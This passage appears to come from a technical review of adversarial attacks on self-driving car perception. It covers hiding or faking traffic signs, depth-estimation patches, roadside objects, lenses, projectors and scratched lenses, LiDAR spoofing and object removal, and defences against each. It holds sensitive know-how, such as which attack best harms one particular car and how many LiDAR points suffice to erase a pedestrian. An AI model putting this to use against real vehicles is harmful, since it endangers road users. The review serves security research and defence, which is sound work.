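All these tests cover 2D detection, in which a model outlines objects in the image without estimating their distance. They do not measure how often an error in a depth map or a 3D box leads to a crash. Tracking and braking distance filter those errors too, but the rates have to come from separate tests.

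### Twelve frames in a row

A simple calculation shows how much can depend on the number of frames. At 60 km/h and 10 frames a second, a car moves 1.67 m per frame. Suppose its detector can first recognise a stationary obstacle at 40 m and has to do so by 20 m, the braking distance calculated earlier. The car covers those 20 m in 12 frames. If one correct detection is enough to make it brake, the attacker has to succeed in all twelve. If the frames are independent and the attack succeeds in each with probability p, the chance is

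P(all twelve succeed) = p¹²

A success rate of 90% per frame gives 28%, and 96% gives 61%.

The answer is very different if the car needs more than one detection. If its tracker waits for three detections in a row, an attacker with a 90% chance of hiding the obstacle in each frame fails only when the car detects it in three consecutive frames. This gives the attacker a 99% chance of hiding the obstacle for the whole 20 m.

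It is unrealistic to assume that errors in successive frames are independent, because the frames show nearly the same scene from nearly the same angle and in the same light. *The missing link* (2021), a paper on safety arguments for perception software, contrasts two causes of error when an oncoming car appears in the wrong place. Errors caused by rain can count as independent, but errors caused by the way the car's surface reflects light will recur in frame after frame. Errors caused by a printed patch are more like the reflection errors, so they also tend to recur.

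For attacks that hide an object, assuming that frames are independent makes the attacker look weaker than they are. In the extreme case, a patch works either throughout an approach or not at all, so a 90% success rate per frame means that 90% of approaches succeed in all twelve frames, whereas independence would give 28%. For a false object that needs to appear only once, the same assumption makes the attacker look stronger than they are, because it makes success almost certain when in the extreme case the rate is still 90%.

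An average also leaves out changes with distance, which make hiding harder. If an attack always works in eight of the twelve frames and works 70% of the time in the other four, its average is still 90%, but the chance of twelve successes falls to 24%. The stop-sign attacks varied much more than this. Wang and colleagues' simulation included that variation, but it dropped detections independently within each stretch of road, so it may have produced fewer long gaps than a real patch would.

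The length of the gaps in detection is often more informative than the average detection rate. In the car-following simulations of *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), detecting the car ahead in more than about 75% of frames did not reduce collisions further, while the longest period without a detection had a much larger effect. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) reports that gaps of more than 0.4 seconds, or four frames in the example above, led to collisions in 27.3% of highway runs.

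### Commercial cars that remember signs

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested published sign-hiding attacks on four popular, commercially available cars from 2023 and 2024. They borrowed or rented the cars and drove them past printed stop and speed-limit signs on the roof of a car park. The attacks were black-box, designed on publicly available models. The researchers tested 30 combinations of three attacks, two substitute models and five pairings of car and sign type, running each combination three times.

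In 28 of the 30, the attack never worked. In the other two, both involving stop signs and the same car, it worked every time. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' tests of transfer to other models. The original figures also did not predict which attacks would work. One attack with a reported transfer rate of 89.8% failed on every car, while one with a rate of 18.9% was one of the two that succeeded.

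In this study, an attack succeeded if the car did not display the sign to its driver at the right time. This tests more of the system than the detector's output alone, but it does not show that the car would move wrongly, and the driver can still see the sign itself.

The success rate may be low partly because the cars store the signs they detect. The researchers showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still registered the sign after 60 seconds, whereas ordinary object tracking typically retains an object for at most three seconds. These cars seem to keep a sign in memory until they pass its location.

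Such a memory affects hiding and faking in opposite ways. Divide the approach into m periods, each just long enough for the car to memorise a sign, and let x be the attack's chance of success in each. A hiding attack has to succeed in every period, while a fake sign has to appear in only one:

hiding: xᵐ

faking: 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ

With five periods and x = 50%, hiding succeeds 3% of the time and faking 97%. When Wang and colleagues applied a more general version of these formulas to one white-box hiding attack, its success rate fell from 56.8% to 6.6%. The formulas again assume independence, so they probably understate the success rate of hiding and overstate that of faking. A defence has to work in only one period to stop hiding, but in every period to stop fake signs.

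Memory cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the one car that did not remember stop signs resisted all six attacks on them, and the car that failed twice did remember them. The test speed may also have mattered. For safety, the researchers drove at 5 mph, which gave the cars 22 seconds to detect a sign over the last 50 m, compared with less than four seconds on a road at 30 mph. The formulas also count a hiding attack as a failure if the car detects the sign at any point before passing it. But a car that brakes by itself could not stop in time from 30 mph if it first detected the sign 5 m away.

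### A graph of how errors spread

Each of these studies followed one kind of error. The 2025 survey by Zhang and colleagues provides a general method, a system error propagation graph. Its nodes are attacks, errors inside the system and physical consequences. Its arrows are labelled with conditions, such as "the LiDAR dominates sensor fusion", that must hold for one error to cause the next. Each node also has attributes, three of which matter most.

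| Attribute | Weakest level | Middle level | Strongest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | The attacker does not control the error | Targeted, but with considerable uncertainty | Precise and reliable control |
| Continuity | A single frame | Several frames, but not consistently | Every frame |
| Distance from the victim | Too far away to affect it directly | Near enough to matter soon | Close enough to require an immediate response |

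Under the survey's rules for moving along the arrows, an attack that succeeds in fewer than 90% of frames reaches at most the middle level of continuity, but tracking can raise it to the top level by filling in the frames where the attack fails. Hard braking and collisions require an error close to the victim.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the method with an attacker who uses laser pulses to create a ghost vehicle in front of a car. On the direct path, the LiDAR detector reports a vehicle just ahead and the planner brakes hard. This path is logically sound but often impractical, because a real vehicle at close range returns a dense set of points that is hard to imitate, and newer LiDARs have protections against spoofing.

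On the second path, the ghost appears at medium range and moves. The attacker sustains it for several frames, long enough for the tracker to assign it a track and a velocity. The predictor extends this movement into the victim's path, and the planner brakes even though the ghost has not entered that path. The attacker doesn't need to fake a close object but must control the ghost's movement over time. If the car also uses cameras, the false LiDAR data must outweigh the camera data.

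The evidence is thinnest for that last condition. Of the 59 attacks on object detection or localisation in the survey, researchers had tested only four against sensor fusion. The other 55 might work against a car with several sensors, but their published success rates do not show whether they would.

The remaining findings mostly concern what an attacker can control outside a laboratory. Weather, light and not knowing the victim's exact equipment make attacks less precise. Keeping a trajectory predictor wrong for six frames is much harder than making it wrong for one. Errors also have to be close to the victim to force a reaction, and they are hardest to create there. Less direct errors, such as a missed traffic sign or a processing delay, cause harm only in particular situations. For example, hiding a stop sign has no effect if the sign is already on the car's map.

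However, some paths to harm are easier than they look. Both Apollo and Autoware use an object's class when matching detections to tracks. In a test on recorded driving data, Zhang and colleagues made the software label a nearby car as a motorcycle for half a second, though the car stayed in the detector's output throughout. The tracker replaced the car's track with a new one, and the predictor stopped predicting the car's movement because the new track had so little history. A localisation error can spread even more widely, because the software uses the vehicle's estimated position to place every object around it.

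The graph supports qualitative reasoning and does not yield a probability of collision. Two experts drew each graph independently and then reconciled their versions. When 15 researchers in the field reviewed graphs of papers they knew well, at least 90% rated them correct or largely correct on every aspect, but only 53% were satisfied with how the graphs represented uncertainty.

### When small errors grow

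In *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*, Zhang, Zhang and Mao (2026) measured how a perception error grows through tracking and prediction. The attacker controlled one of a group of cars that exchange sensor data by radio, and knew the perception model they share. The attacker's false data shifted the apparent position of a real vehicle near the victim by no more than half a metre per frame. Over several frames, the tracking error built up to about 1.4 m, which caused an average error of 3 to 5 m in the vehicle's predicted path.

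In single frames, where larger shifts were allowed, the attack moved the vehicle's box close to the intended position in 75–94% of simulated cases. Over whole scenarios, the vehicle's predicted path came within 3 m of the victim, the study's threshold for emergency braking, in only 19–50% of cases. On data recorded from real vehicles, single-frame success was still 76%, but only 7–11% of scenarios crossed the threshold. When the researchers let a simulated victim react, it braked needlessly in nine of 12 scenarios. In another ten scenarios, the attack made an approaching vehicle seem to move away, and the risk of collision rose in four of them.

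An end-to-end driving network may have no explicit tracker to filter out a few bad frames. *AD²* tested two such networks on a simulated 1,130 m route and disturbed only their cameras. Even intermittent disturbances caused severe failures, and *AD²* reports that the driving score, which combines route progress with penalties for collisions and traffic violations, fell by up to 99%. The test covered only one route, but its results give no reason to expect such networks to ignore brief errors as a tracker does.

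The effect on safety can also be hard to predict from the size of the error. *ReasonBreak* (2026) attacked driving models that reason in words before they choose a path and found that the consequences differed by model and type of incident. Some of the models' paths were unstable even without an attack, and disturbing them sometimes prevented one failure while causing another.

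## Monocular depth: patches, misleading objects and tampered lenses

A monocular depth model infers every distance from visual cues in a single image, so an attacker who can change those cues can change the estimated distances. The attacker can cover an object with a pattern, place something else near it in the camera's view, or interfere with the light before it reaches the sensor. These attacks require very different kinds of access, and researchers have tested some much more realistically than others.

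### Cues that stand in for distance

On a flat road, an object's size in the image and the point where it meets the road give the same information about its distance. If the camera is at height c, an object of height H at distance Z appears fH/Z pixels tall and meets the road fc/Z pixels below the horizon. The ratio of the two is H/c at every distance. Cheng, Liang and colleagues used this relationship to place cars realistically in the test images for their 2022 paper, *Physical Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation with Optimal Adversarial Patches*.

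Familiar size is a misleading cue when an object is unusually large or small, and so is ground position when the horizon isn't where the model expects it. In the earlier example, the tyres of a car 30 m away appear 50 pixels below the horizon. If the car carrying the camera pitches down by one degree under braking, the whole scene moves up in the image by about 17.5 pixels. A model that assumes the usual horizon would then place the other car at 46 m.

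Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Optical Lens Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation for Autonomous Driving*, edited images in ways that help separate the two cues, apparent size and ground position. They used MonoDepth2, an open-source model from 2019 and the standard target in this field. Cropping a whole picture to 60% and enlarging it, which scales both cues together, lowered the estimate for a car from 21.1 m to 14.0 m. The pinhole formula predicts 12.6 m. Shrinking only the area around another car to 60% raised the estimate from 14.0 m to just 14.8 m, although size alone would imply 23.3 m. This fits Van Dijk and de Croon's finding that a network can largely ignore an object's apparent size.

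Perspective and texture cues come from the scene as a whole. Road edges converge towards the horizon, and the texture of grass or tarmac gets finer and fainter with distance. Both cues can mislead, because lines on a nearby object may look like a continuation of lines in the background, and a fine pattern close up can resemble a coarse one far away. In *π-Jack*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2024) examined which pixels most influenced MonoDepth2's depth estimate for a chosen object. These pixels were on the pavement and the distant treeline for a road sign, and on the road and a building beside it for a car. An attacker may therefore be able to change the estimated distance of an object without touching it.

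### Patterns on a vehicle

The first attacks on depth models changed pixels in image files, so the attacker needed digital access to the image. In 2020, Wong and colleagues showed that faint changes of this kind could alter a depth map almost arbitrarily. The same year, Yamanaka and colleagues printed adversarial patches that worked in front of a real camera but were conspicuous.

Cheng and colleagues designed a patch that looks like dirt or rust and covers only a ninth of a car's rear. They had white-box access to the depth model when they designed it. On three routes with a real vehicle, the patch caused an average depth error of more than 6 m, and the error spread well beyond the patch's edges. They also fed the depth maps to a 3D object detector that treats them as an artificial point cloud. The detector found the car in 90.70% of frames without the patch and 5.16% with it.

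A patch on the back of a car has no effect on a camera at the car's side, which can't see it. *Physical 3D Adversarial Attacks against Monocular Depth Estimation in Autonomous Driving* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2024) presented 3D2Fool, which repeats a pattern over the whole body. In a driving simulator, it shifted MonoDepth2's depth estimates by 12.75 m on average, compared with 3.07 m for a random coloured texture and 2.8 to 6.9 m for four earlier patch designs spread over the body in the same way.

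The paper's claim of depth errors over 10 m in physical tests is based on a 1:24 scale model of a Tesla, which the researchers photographed with a phone. A car of that size half a metre away fills as much of the image as a real one at 12 m, according to the pinhole formula. The measured errors of 10.2 m outdoors and 10.7 m indoors are therefore errors in the depth model's estimates for a miniature. A full-size car would add large curved panels, reflections and movement. The simulated camera was also only 3 to 15 m from the target, while a car travelling at 60 km/h needs about 20 m to stop for a stationary vehicle, so the results are most relevant to slow traffic.

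### Ordinary objects at the roadside

*π-Jack* uses objects that would not look suspicious beside a road, such as a ladder or a bin. Zheng, Hu and colleagues explain the effect by perspective. A model may associate the added object with a more distant one that has similar lines or texture, and assign both a similar depth. The added object can also hide the point where the target meets the ground, which is one of the best cues to the target's distance. In one real scene, a ladder made the model estimate that a distant tree was closer than it was. In another, a traffic sign covered the foot of a tree and increased its estimated distance.

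The researchers call the attack black-box because it needs no weights or gradients, but it does need the camera's parameters and the model's depth map for each trial image. An attacker at the roadside would therefore have to use a substitute model. Objects chosen using MonoDepth2 also worked on DepthHints and ManyDepth, though the average errors they caused were about 2 m and 3 m smaller than on MonoDepth2.

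The paper's main result, a mean depth error of 14.75 m, comes from recorded street images into which the researchers rendered the objects. With real objects in 200 scenes at test sites and on closed roads, the mean error was 10.14 m. Both figures measure how far the estimate moved in either direction, so they are not average overestimates. They also include targets that matter little to a driver. In the rendered scenes, the median error was 19.7 m for trees but 11.2 m for vehicles and 10.2 m for traffic signs. *Guided Diffusion-based Generation of Adversarial Objects for Real-World Monocular Depth Estimation Attacks* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) criticises earlier tests for including such targets, since a misjudged tree or building seldom affects a driving decision.

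All the crashes in *π-Jack* happened in simulation. On roads without other traffic, the simulated car made improper lane changes in 63.4% of cases, braked abruptly in 55.0%, and left its course and hit something in 23.9%. With traffic, it collided with vehicles or pedestrians in 42.4%. All these rates were zero without the attack. The car used BEVDet, a 3D detector that estimates depth internally, rather than any of the three depth models from the main experiments. The incident rates fell when the added object was in an influential part of the image for less than 100 milliseconds, the time a car at 60 km/h takes to travel 1.7 m.

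### Lenses, projectors and scratches

An attacker can manipulate the size cue by putting a lens in front of the camera. If the lens multiplies every image height by m, the pinhole formula turns a true distance Z into Z/m. For a car 30 m away, a lens that shrinks its image height from 50 pixels to 40 should make it appear to be at 37.5 m. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the depth model, but must attach the lens and a holder to the victim's car and rely on nobody noticing.

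Zhou and colleagues tested this on a phone and on a research car with roof cameras, using targets 6, 9 and 12 m away. They report average error rates of 11.48% for lenses that shrink the image and 29.84% for lenses that enlarge it. These rates measure how far the model's output was from the false distance the attacker intended, so a lower rate means a more precise attack. But the model's estimates were already 3% to 15% off the true distance without a lens, so an 11% error is not strong evidence that the attacker can control the estimated distance.

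In individual measurements on the phone, a shrinking lens increased the target's estimated distance by at most about 4 m, from 12.7 m to 16.7 m. On the car's cameras, the largest shift was 2.3 m, and in 11 of 27 settings the lens made the target appear nearer, the opposite of what the attacker wanted. The lens was often too small to fill the car camera's view, and blur added to the error.

An attacker with a projector doesn't need to touch either vehicle. In *Projection-based Adversarial Attack using Physics-in-the-Loop Optimization for Monocular Depth Estimation*, Kusakabe, Hirose and colleagues (2025) projected coloured light onto furniture in a 1/12-scale model of a room. They refined the patterns by projecting them onto the scene and checking the depth model's output, because patterns designed in simulation had worked much less well when projected. Against Depth Anything V2, a 2024 model,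 the search took about 54,000 trial projections, which would be impossible on a moving car in traffic. The final pattern removed roughly two-thirds of a locker's apparent depth relative to the wall behind it. The light is plainly visible, and it can only brighten a surface, so strong daylight would probably weaken the attack.

A scratched lens has almost no effect until a bright, compact light shines through the damaged area. The scratch then spreads the light into a streak, and if the streak lands near another vehicle in the image, it disturbs the outlines and contrast the model uses to infer depth. At night, the other vehicle's headlights can supply the light. In edited driving images, *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* reports depth estimates shifting by up to 32% nearer and 36% farther, depending on the model. Random scratches caused average shifts of less than 8%, so ordinary wear is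 much less of a problem than a deliberately designed scratch.

The physical test used two synchronised cameras on a tripod, one behind a clean cover and one behind a scratched cover, while an SUV drove towards them. Depth estimates shifted by about 4.7 m in daylight and 7.0 m at night. With the SUV's lights off at night, the scratched cover changed one model's depth estimates by only 0.1% on average. The effect was strongest when the SUV was about 20 m away. Scratches optimised on one set of scenes kept 24% to 92% of their effect on new scenes and vehicles seen from similar positions. The study did not test cameras behind a windscreen, where many cars have their main forward camera.

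| Attack | Access and knowledge | Appearance | When it works | Most realistic test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch on a car | The car that carries it; white-box or a substitute | Dirt or rust | While the patch is in view | Real car on three routes |
| Full-body texture | The car that carries it; white-box or a substitute | Patterned from end to end | From most angles, best at close range | 1:24 scale model |
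| Roadside objects | The scene; depth output or a substitute | Ordinary | While the object affects the target's cues | 200 real scenes, no automated driving |
| Extra lens | The victim's camera; no model knowledge | Visible attachment | All the time | Research car, targets at 6–12 m |
| Projector | Line of sight to the target; depth output | Bright coloured pattern | While the projector is on | 1/12-scale room |
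| Scratch | The victim's camera; camera details and a substitute | Ordinary wear | When a bright light hits it at a suitable angle | Fixed cameras, approaching SUV |

The patch has the best evidence from real driving, and the lens scratch has the best-controlled physical test. An attacker who wants to harm one particular car would probably prefer the scratch because it stays on that car's camera, whereas a roadside object affects any susceptible car that passes.

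### What a 14-metre error does to braking

Suppose a car approaches a stationary vehicle at 60 km/h, or 16.7 m/s, and its depth model overestimates the distance by a constant 14 m. Every reaction that depends on distance then comes 14 m too late:

delay = 14 / 16.7 = 0.84 s

At 7 m/s², the car needs 20 m to stop. If it starts braking when the estimated distance is 20 m, the vehicle ahead is really 6 m away, and the car hits it at about 50 km/h. If it starts braking hard at an estimated 40 m, it still has 26 m and stops in time. *π-Jack*'s median error for vehicles, 11.2 m, would delay braking by 0.67 s if the error is an overestimate. An underestimate would make the car brake too early.

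A car that brakes according to time to contact may avoid the delay. Time to contact is distance divided by closing speed. If the model multiplies every distance by the same factor k, the closing speed calculated from successive estimates is also k times too high, and the error cancels out:

kZ / kv = Z / v

A constant offset doesn't cancel out. Adding 14 m to every distance estimate leaves the closing speed correct but makes the time to contact 0.84 s too long. Measuring how fast the vehicle's image grows avoids the depth model, and works as long as the software can still outline the vehicle accurately, which a patch may also prevent.

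Tracking helps most against sudden errors. A jump of 14 m between frames a tenth of a second apart implies a speed of 140 m/s, which a tracker can reject as impossible. But if a patch has worked since the car first detected the vehicle, there is no jump, and the error becomes part of the track.

An error that grows gradually can be worse than a constant one because it also distorts the estimated closing speed. In its strongest daytime case, the scratched lens made a vehicle at 20 m appear about 26 m away. Suppose the error grows steadily from zero at 30 m to 6 m at 20 m. A car approaching at 60 km/h covers those 10 m in 0.6 seconds, but the estimated distance shrinks by only 4 m. The calculated closing speed is then 6.7 m/s instead of 16.7, and the calculated time to contact is 3.9 seconds instead of 1.2.

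### Production cars and the painted wall

Papers on depth attacks routinely cite Tesla to show that the threat is real. Zheng, Hu and colleagues write that Tesla has put monocular depth estimation into production vehicles. Like Zheng, Lin and colleagues, they cite recorded presentations, including a 2020 talk by Andrej Karpathy, who then led Tesla's AI team. These presentations are good evidence that Tesla's engineers were training such networks at the time, but weak evidence about what controls a Tesla's brakes in 2026. In 2022, Tesla presented a different design, a network that predicts occupancy from several cameras and successive frames.

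The attacks targeted open-source models. Some of the *π-Jack* experiments used the factory-fitted front camera of an Audi Q7, but the depth estimates came from the researchers' own software, so the results don't show how large the errors would be in a commercial car.

A more famous test did use a commercial car. In March 2025, the YouTube creator Mark Rober drove a Tesla Model Y at a polystyrene wall painted to look like the road behind it. The car was running Autopilot, Tesla's basic driver-assistance system, and went through the wall. A car with LiDAR stopped. Critics objected that Rober had not used Tesla's more advanced Full Self-Driving software, and that the footage appeared to show Autopilot switching off just before the impact. Another YouTube creator, Kyle Paul, then repeated the test with Full Self-Driving. A Model Y with older hardware failed to stop, but a Cybertruck with newer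 hardware stopped.

These demonstrations involved few runs and no access to the cars' internal estimates, so they can't show whether a depth model was at fault. A late disengagement also wouldn't explain why the car had not braked earlier. The Cybertruck's result suggests that cameras alone can detect such a wall.

In a single image taken from the right spot, a perfect painting of the road is indistinguishable from the real one. Suppose the painted wall is 40 m away and shows a car that seems to be at 100 m. After one second at 60 km/h, the wall is 23.3 m away and the painted car looks 71% larger in the image, while a real car parked 100 m away would look only 20% larger. A system that compares frames can detect this difference, but it needs to do so early enough to brake.

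### Checking depth with a second view

ManyDepth, one of the depth models that already compare frames, matches the current image against earlier ones and infers geometry from the camera's movement between them. It had the smallest error of the three standard models in four studies. The table shows how far each attack shifted the depth estimates, in metres or as a share of the original estimate.

| Attack | MonoDepth2 | DepthHints | ManyDepth | Other model |
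|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch on a car, edited images | 16.8 m | 15.2 m | 6.3 m | |
| 3D2Fool, simulator | 12.8 m | 10.3 m | 6.8 m | 2.2 m (RobustDepth) |
| *π-Jack*, rendered objects | 14.8 m | 12.8 m | 11.3 m | |
| Four generated objects, edited images | 59% | 46% | 43% | 29% (Depth Anything) |

ManyDepth has part of its advantage in the *π-Jack* row because the researchers chose the objects using MonoDepth2. Comparing frames also works best for things that stand still. If the vehicle ahead moves at the same speed as the camera, its image barely changes, and the network has to rely on single-image cues. A second camera that takes its picture at the same moment doesn't have this problem.

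A stereo system finds the same point in the images from two cameras a distance B apart and measures how far it has shifted between them. This shift, the disparity d, gives the distance:

Z = fB / d

With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and cameras 30 cm apart, a point 30 m away has a disparity of 10 pixels. Calculating depth from disparity doesn't require assuming the object's size, so a small replica or a painted wall shouldn't cause a wrong estimate. But the system must match the right points between the two images. If it matches the wrong ones and gets a disparity of 20 pixels, it places the object at 15 m.

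Stereo attacks aim to cause such mismatches. Zhou and colleagues describe an earlier attack, DoubleStar (2022), which shone two lights at a stereo camera to create a false obstacle at long range. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* reports a similar error with no attacker present. With a scratched cover over one half of a commercial stereo camera, the device reported a continuous surface about 2 m away in a region that was really 21 m away, probably because a streak in one image has no true counterpart in the other. The paper reports this for a single scene, so it shows that a second view can fail but not how often.

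It may be most useful to treat such a conflict as a sign of a damaged sensor. A car with overlapping cameras could compare their depth estimates over many scenes and flag any camera whose estimates repeatedly differ from the others when bright lights are in view. The study similarly recommends inspecting the optical path instead of trying to repair the depth map afterwards.

### Training and filtering

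Adversarial training adds attacked images to the training data so that the model learns to resist them. This is harder for depth models than for classifiers because many depth models train without known distances. These self-supervised models predict depth for one frame, use it to reconstruct a neighbouring frame, and learn from the mismatch. If the same adversarial object appears in both frames, the model may learn a stable but wrong depth.

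In 2023, Cheng and colleagues published a training method that puts the adversarial object into only the later of the two frames. The model then has to produce a depth consistent with a frame without the object, which counteracts the bias that the object would introduce. Zheng, Hu and colleagues tested both this method and conventional adversarial training against *π-Jack*. Conventional training reduced the errors of the three depth models by 6% to 15%, and the newer method reduced them by 16% to 23%. MonoDepth2 was still off by 12.3 m. The training used only 100 examples of the attack, so a larger and more varied set might work better. Zheng, Hu and colleagues also designed the attack themselves, and they tested the method on roadside objects, whereas Cheng and colleagues had developed it for patches.

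Adversarial training also did little against scratches once the attacker adapted. The scratched-lens study retrained md4all, a depth model built for night and bad weather, on images with simulated streaks, then designed new scratches against the retrained model. At night, these made vehicles appear 33.5% nearer, compared with 32.4% before the retraining. Retraining also raised the model's night-time error without an attack from 13.9% to 19.8%.

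Removing the streaks from the image before estimating depth only partly corrected the depth errors. One flare-removal program reduced the largest night-time overestimate from 23.0% to 21.5%, but increased processing time from about 15 to 170 milliseconds per frame, long enough for a car at 60 km/h to travel another 2.6 m. Another program reduced the overestimate to 19.6%, but also erased real headlights. A common contrast-enhancement filter increased the night-time underestimate from 32.4% to 37.8%.

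### Whether newer depth models resist attacks

Most of the attacks described here targeted networks from around 2019 to 2021. Depth foundation models, which learn from millions of varied images, have since become much more accurate. Limited but fairly consistent evidence suggests that they are also less affected by attacks, though not immune.

The most direct comparison comes from Chen and colleagues, who used an image generator to add natural-looking objects to 459 real street scenes and measured how far the target's estimated distance shifted. With four added objects, the shift was 29% for Depth Anything, an early foundation model, and 59% for MonoDepth2. An older attack, which disguises a patch as a road marking, shifted MonoDepth2 by 31% and Depth Anything by only 4%, so testing that attack alone would have made Depth Anything look nearly immune. These figures come from edited images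 and assume an attacker with white-box access.

Kusakabe and colleagues' projector attack on Depth Anything V2 is physical evidence of the same kind. Their search against this model used about twice as many trial projections as their searches against a network from 2016. But they had decided in advance to allow more trials, and they attacked the smallest version of the model in one miniature room, so the difference doesn't measure how much harder the newer model is to attack.

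*Evaluating Robustness of Monocular Depth Estimation with Procedural Scene Perturbations* (Nugent, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested nine recent models without an attacker, using 13,693 rendered variations of 38 scenes that changed one thing at a time. The models were robust to new lighting, but their accuracy varied about three times as much when the focal length changed and the camera moved to keep the object the same size in the image. They were also sensitive to camera rotation and to partial occlusion of the object. Depth Pro was the most accurate model overall, but UniDepthV2 was the most stable, so accuracy on a standard benchmark is not a reliable guide to robustness.

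A model that resists ordinary changes in lighting may still be vulnerable to a light pattern that someone has optimised. The sensitivity to focal length is more worrying, because an extra lens changes the camera's effective focal length. Nugent and colleagues also corrected each model's overall scale before scoring it, so their results leave out scale errors. These errors caused most of the failures in Jiang and colleagues' tests, and they matter most for a car that brakes at a fixed distance.

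## LiDAR object detection: false and missing objects

A LiDAR measures distance instead of inferring it, so a misleading size or a painted wall has no effect on it. An attacker has to corrupt the measurement itself, usually by shining light into the receiver at the right moment. In 2019, researchers could make a detector report a car that wasn't there by adding about 60 points to a scan. By 2025, a team had hidden a pedestrian from the LiDAR on a car driving at 60 km/h. Meanwhile, manufacturers added features that make LiDARs harder to attack, though mainly for other reasons.

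### How a false echo replaces a real one

A conventional LiDAR cannot distinguish its own echoes from other light, so an attacker can place a false point by timing a flash of light. The sensor tested in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* accepts light for about 667 nanoseconds after each pulse, so false points can appear up to 100 m away.

LiDARs in automated cars usually record only the strongest return in each direction. Hau, Co and colleagues (2021) point out in *Object Removal Attacks on LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors* that a false return therefore replaces the real one. An attacker can hide a pedestrian by adding false points several metres behind the pedestrian, which removes the real points on the pedestrian's body from the scan.

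Injection requires more precision than removal. The false points have to appear where the attacker wants the false object, so the attacker must know where the LiDAR is pointing at each moment. Removal only requires the real points to end up somewhere else. The attacker can move them behind the object, or so close to the car that the sensor discards them as below its minimum range. The attacker can also flood the receiver with so many flashes that the recorded distances become random, which requires no knowledge of the scan. But removal has to last longer, because the object must stay hidden until the car can no longer stop.

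### Why 60 points could pass for a car

The first published spoofing attack on a LiDAR, in 2015, recorded the sensor's pulses and sent them back late, so it could only create points farther away than the attacker. Later attacks could also create closer points because the LiDAR fires in a regular pattern, which lets an attacker who detects one pulse predict the next.

The 2019 study first replayed known patterns of false points, such as a wall, against the detector in Baidu's Apollo, but none made it detect an obstacle. The researchers suspected that the points covered too narrow an angle, about 8 degrees horizontally. A real car 1.8 m wide and 5 m away spans about 20 degrees.

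They then used white-box access to search for arrangements of points that the network would mistake for a vehicle. A standard optimisation method succeeded 30% of the time, because it tended to get stuck on arrangements that were only slightly better than similar ones. Combining it with a broader search over positions raised the success rate to about 75%. In Apollo's simulator, using recorded driving data, the false vehicle made a moving car brake suddenly and kept another car waiting at a traffic light.

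*Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) increased the number of false points an attacker could reliably create to about 200, and explained why even 60 could be enough to fake a car. A car just ahead returns about 2,000 points, but one mostly hidden behind another car returns far fewer, and detectors learn to recognise these sparse cars too. The detectors in the study did not check whether anything was blocking the view, so an attacker could copy the points of a mostly hidden car and place them on the open road.

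With 60 points, this black-box attack succeeded about 80% of the time against three different types of detector. The optimised patterns from 2019 were much more specific to one network. In a test of 20 that fooled a newer version of Apollo, none fooled either of the other two detectors.

### Checking whether an object could be real

The 2020 study also based a defence on this weakness. A solid car should stop the laser, so its bounding box should contain little space that the laser has passed through, and few points should appear directly behind it. Checking detections for these two properties reduced the attack's success rate to 5.5%. A redesigned detector, which also processes the scan from the LiDAR's own viewpoint, reduced it to 2.3%.

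The first of these methods relies on real cars returning many points, so it works poorly for pedestrians and cyclists. Hau, Demetriou and colleagues (2020), in *Shadow-Catcher*, check the shadow instead, the area behind an object that the laser cannot reach. For a LiDAR at height H and an object of height h at distance d, the shadow on flat ground has length

l = d h / (H − h)

A car 1.5 m tall and 8 m away should leave a 24 m shadow if the LiDAR is 2 m above the road. A false car made of a few points does not block the laser, so the sensor still records much of the ground behind it.

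In 120 recorded street scenes, 597 of 607 real objects had an identifiable shadow. Shadow-Catcher detected abnormal shadows with more than 94% accuracy and took at most about 20 milliseconds per object. Attackers could exploit this check by placing false points in a real pedestrian's shadow so that the software rejects the pedestrian. Hau and colleagues tested this attack and report that the system withstood it.

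The paper assumes that an attacker can create at most 200 points, and under that assumption the check is reliable only up to about 10 m. Farther away, a LiDAR records so few points on the ground that an attacker could remove them and produce a convincing shadow. The paper also concludes that no defence would work against an attacker who could match the LiDAR's point density.

Another approach checks an object's history. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (You, Hau and Demetriou, 2021) uses earlier scans to predict where objects should be, and flags any detected object missing from the prediction. The prototype caught more than 98% of false cars. Its predictions matched real pedestrians less well than real cars, and matched cyclists poorly.

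However, each false car in this test appeared in only a single frame. A tracker that waits for several consecutive detections would ignore such an object anyway, so the prototype solved the easier part of the problem. The harder case is a false car that persists for seconds and so acquires a history. Discarding every object that appears suddenly would also be dangerous, because a child who runs out from behind a parked van has no history.

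All these checks examine objects that the detector has reported. They cannot help with an object that is missing from the scan.

### Making real objects disappear

Hau and colleagues kept the 200-point limit but shifted real points backwards in recorded scans to hide objects. Recall, the share of real objects that a detector finds, fell below 25% for pedestrians and cyclists on both detectors tested. Cars and objects close to the LiDAR were harder to hide.

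The reason is the number of points they return. *Shadow-Catcher* gives these averages for the KITTI recordings, which most of these studies use:

| Distance | Points on a car | Points on a pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| 5–10 m | 2,040 | 455 |
| 10–15 m | 865 | 207 |
| 15–20 m | 405 | 99 |
| 20–25 m | 208 | 62 |

At 20 m, the braking distance from 60 km/h, 200 points are more than enough to replace every point on a pedestrian. On a car slightly closer than that, they can replace only about half the points.

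These removals were digital. Physical attacks followed, and by 2023 researchers could remove objects from a LiDAR's scan from up to 15 m away. In 2024, a flooding attack hid five cars from a detector.

### What newer sensors check

Recent LiDARs have features that make these attacks harder. One is timing randomisation, which varies when the sensor fires so that an attacker cannot predict the next pulse from the previous one. This stops injection and removal attacks that depend on synchronisation, but not flooding.

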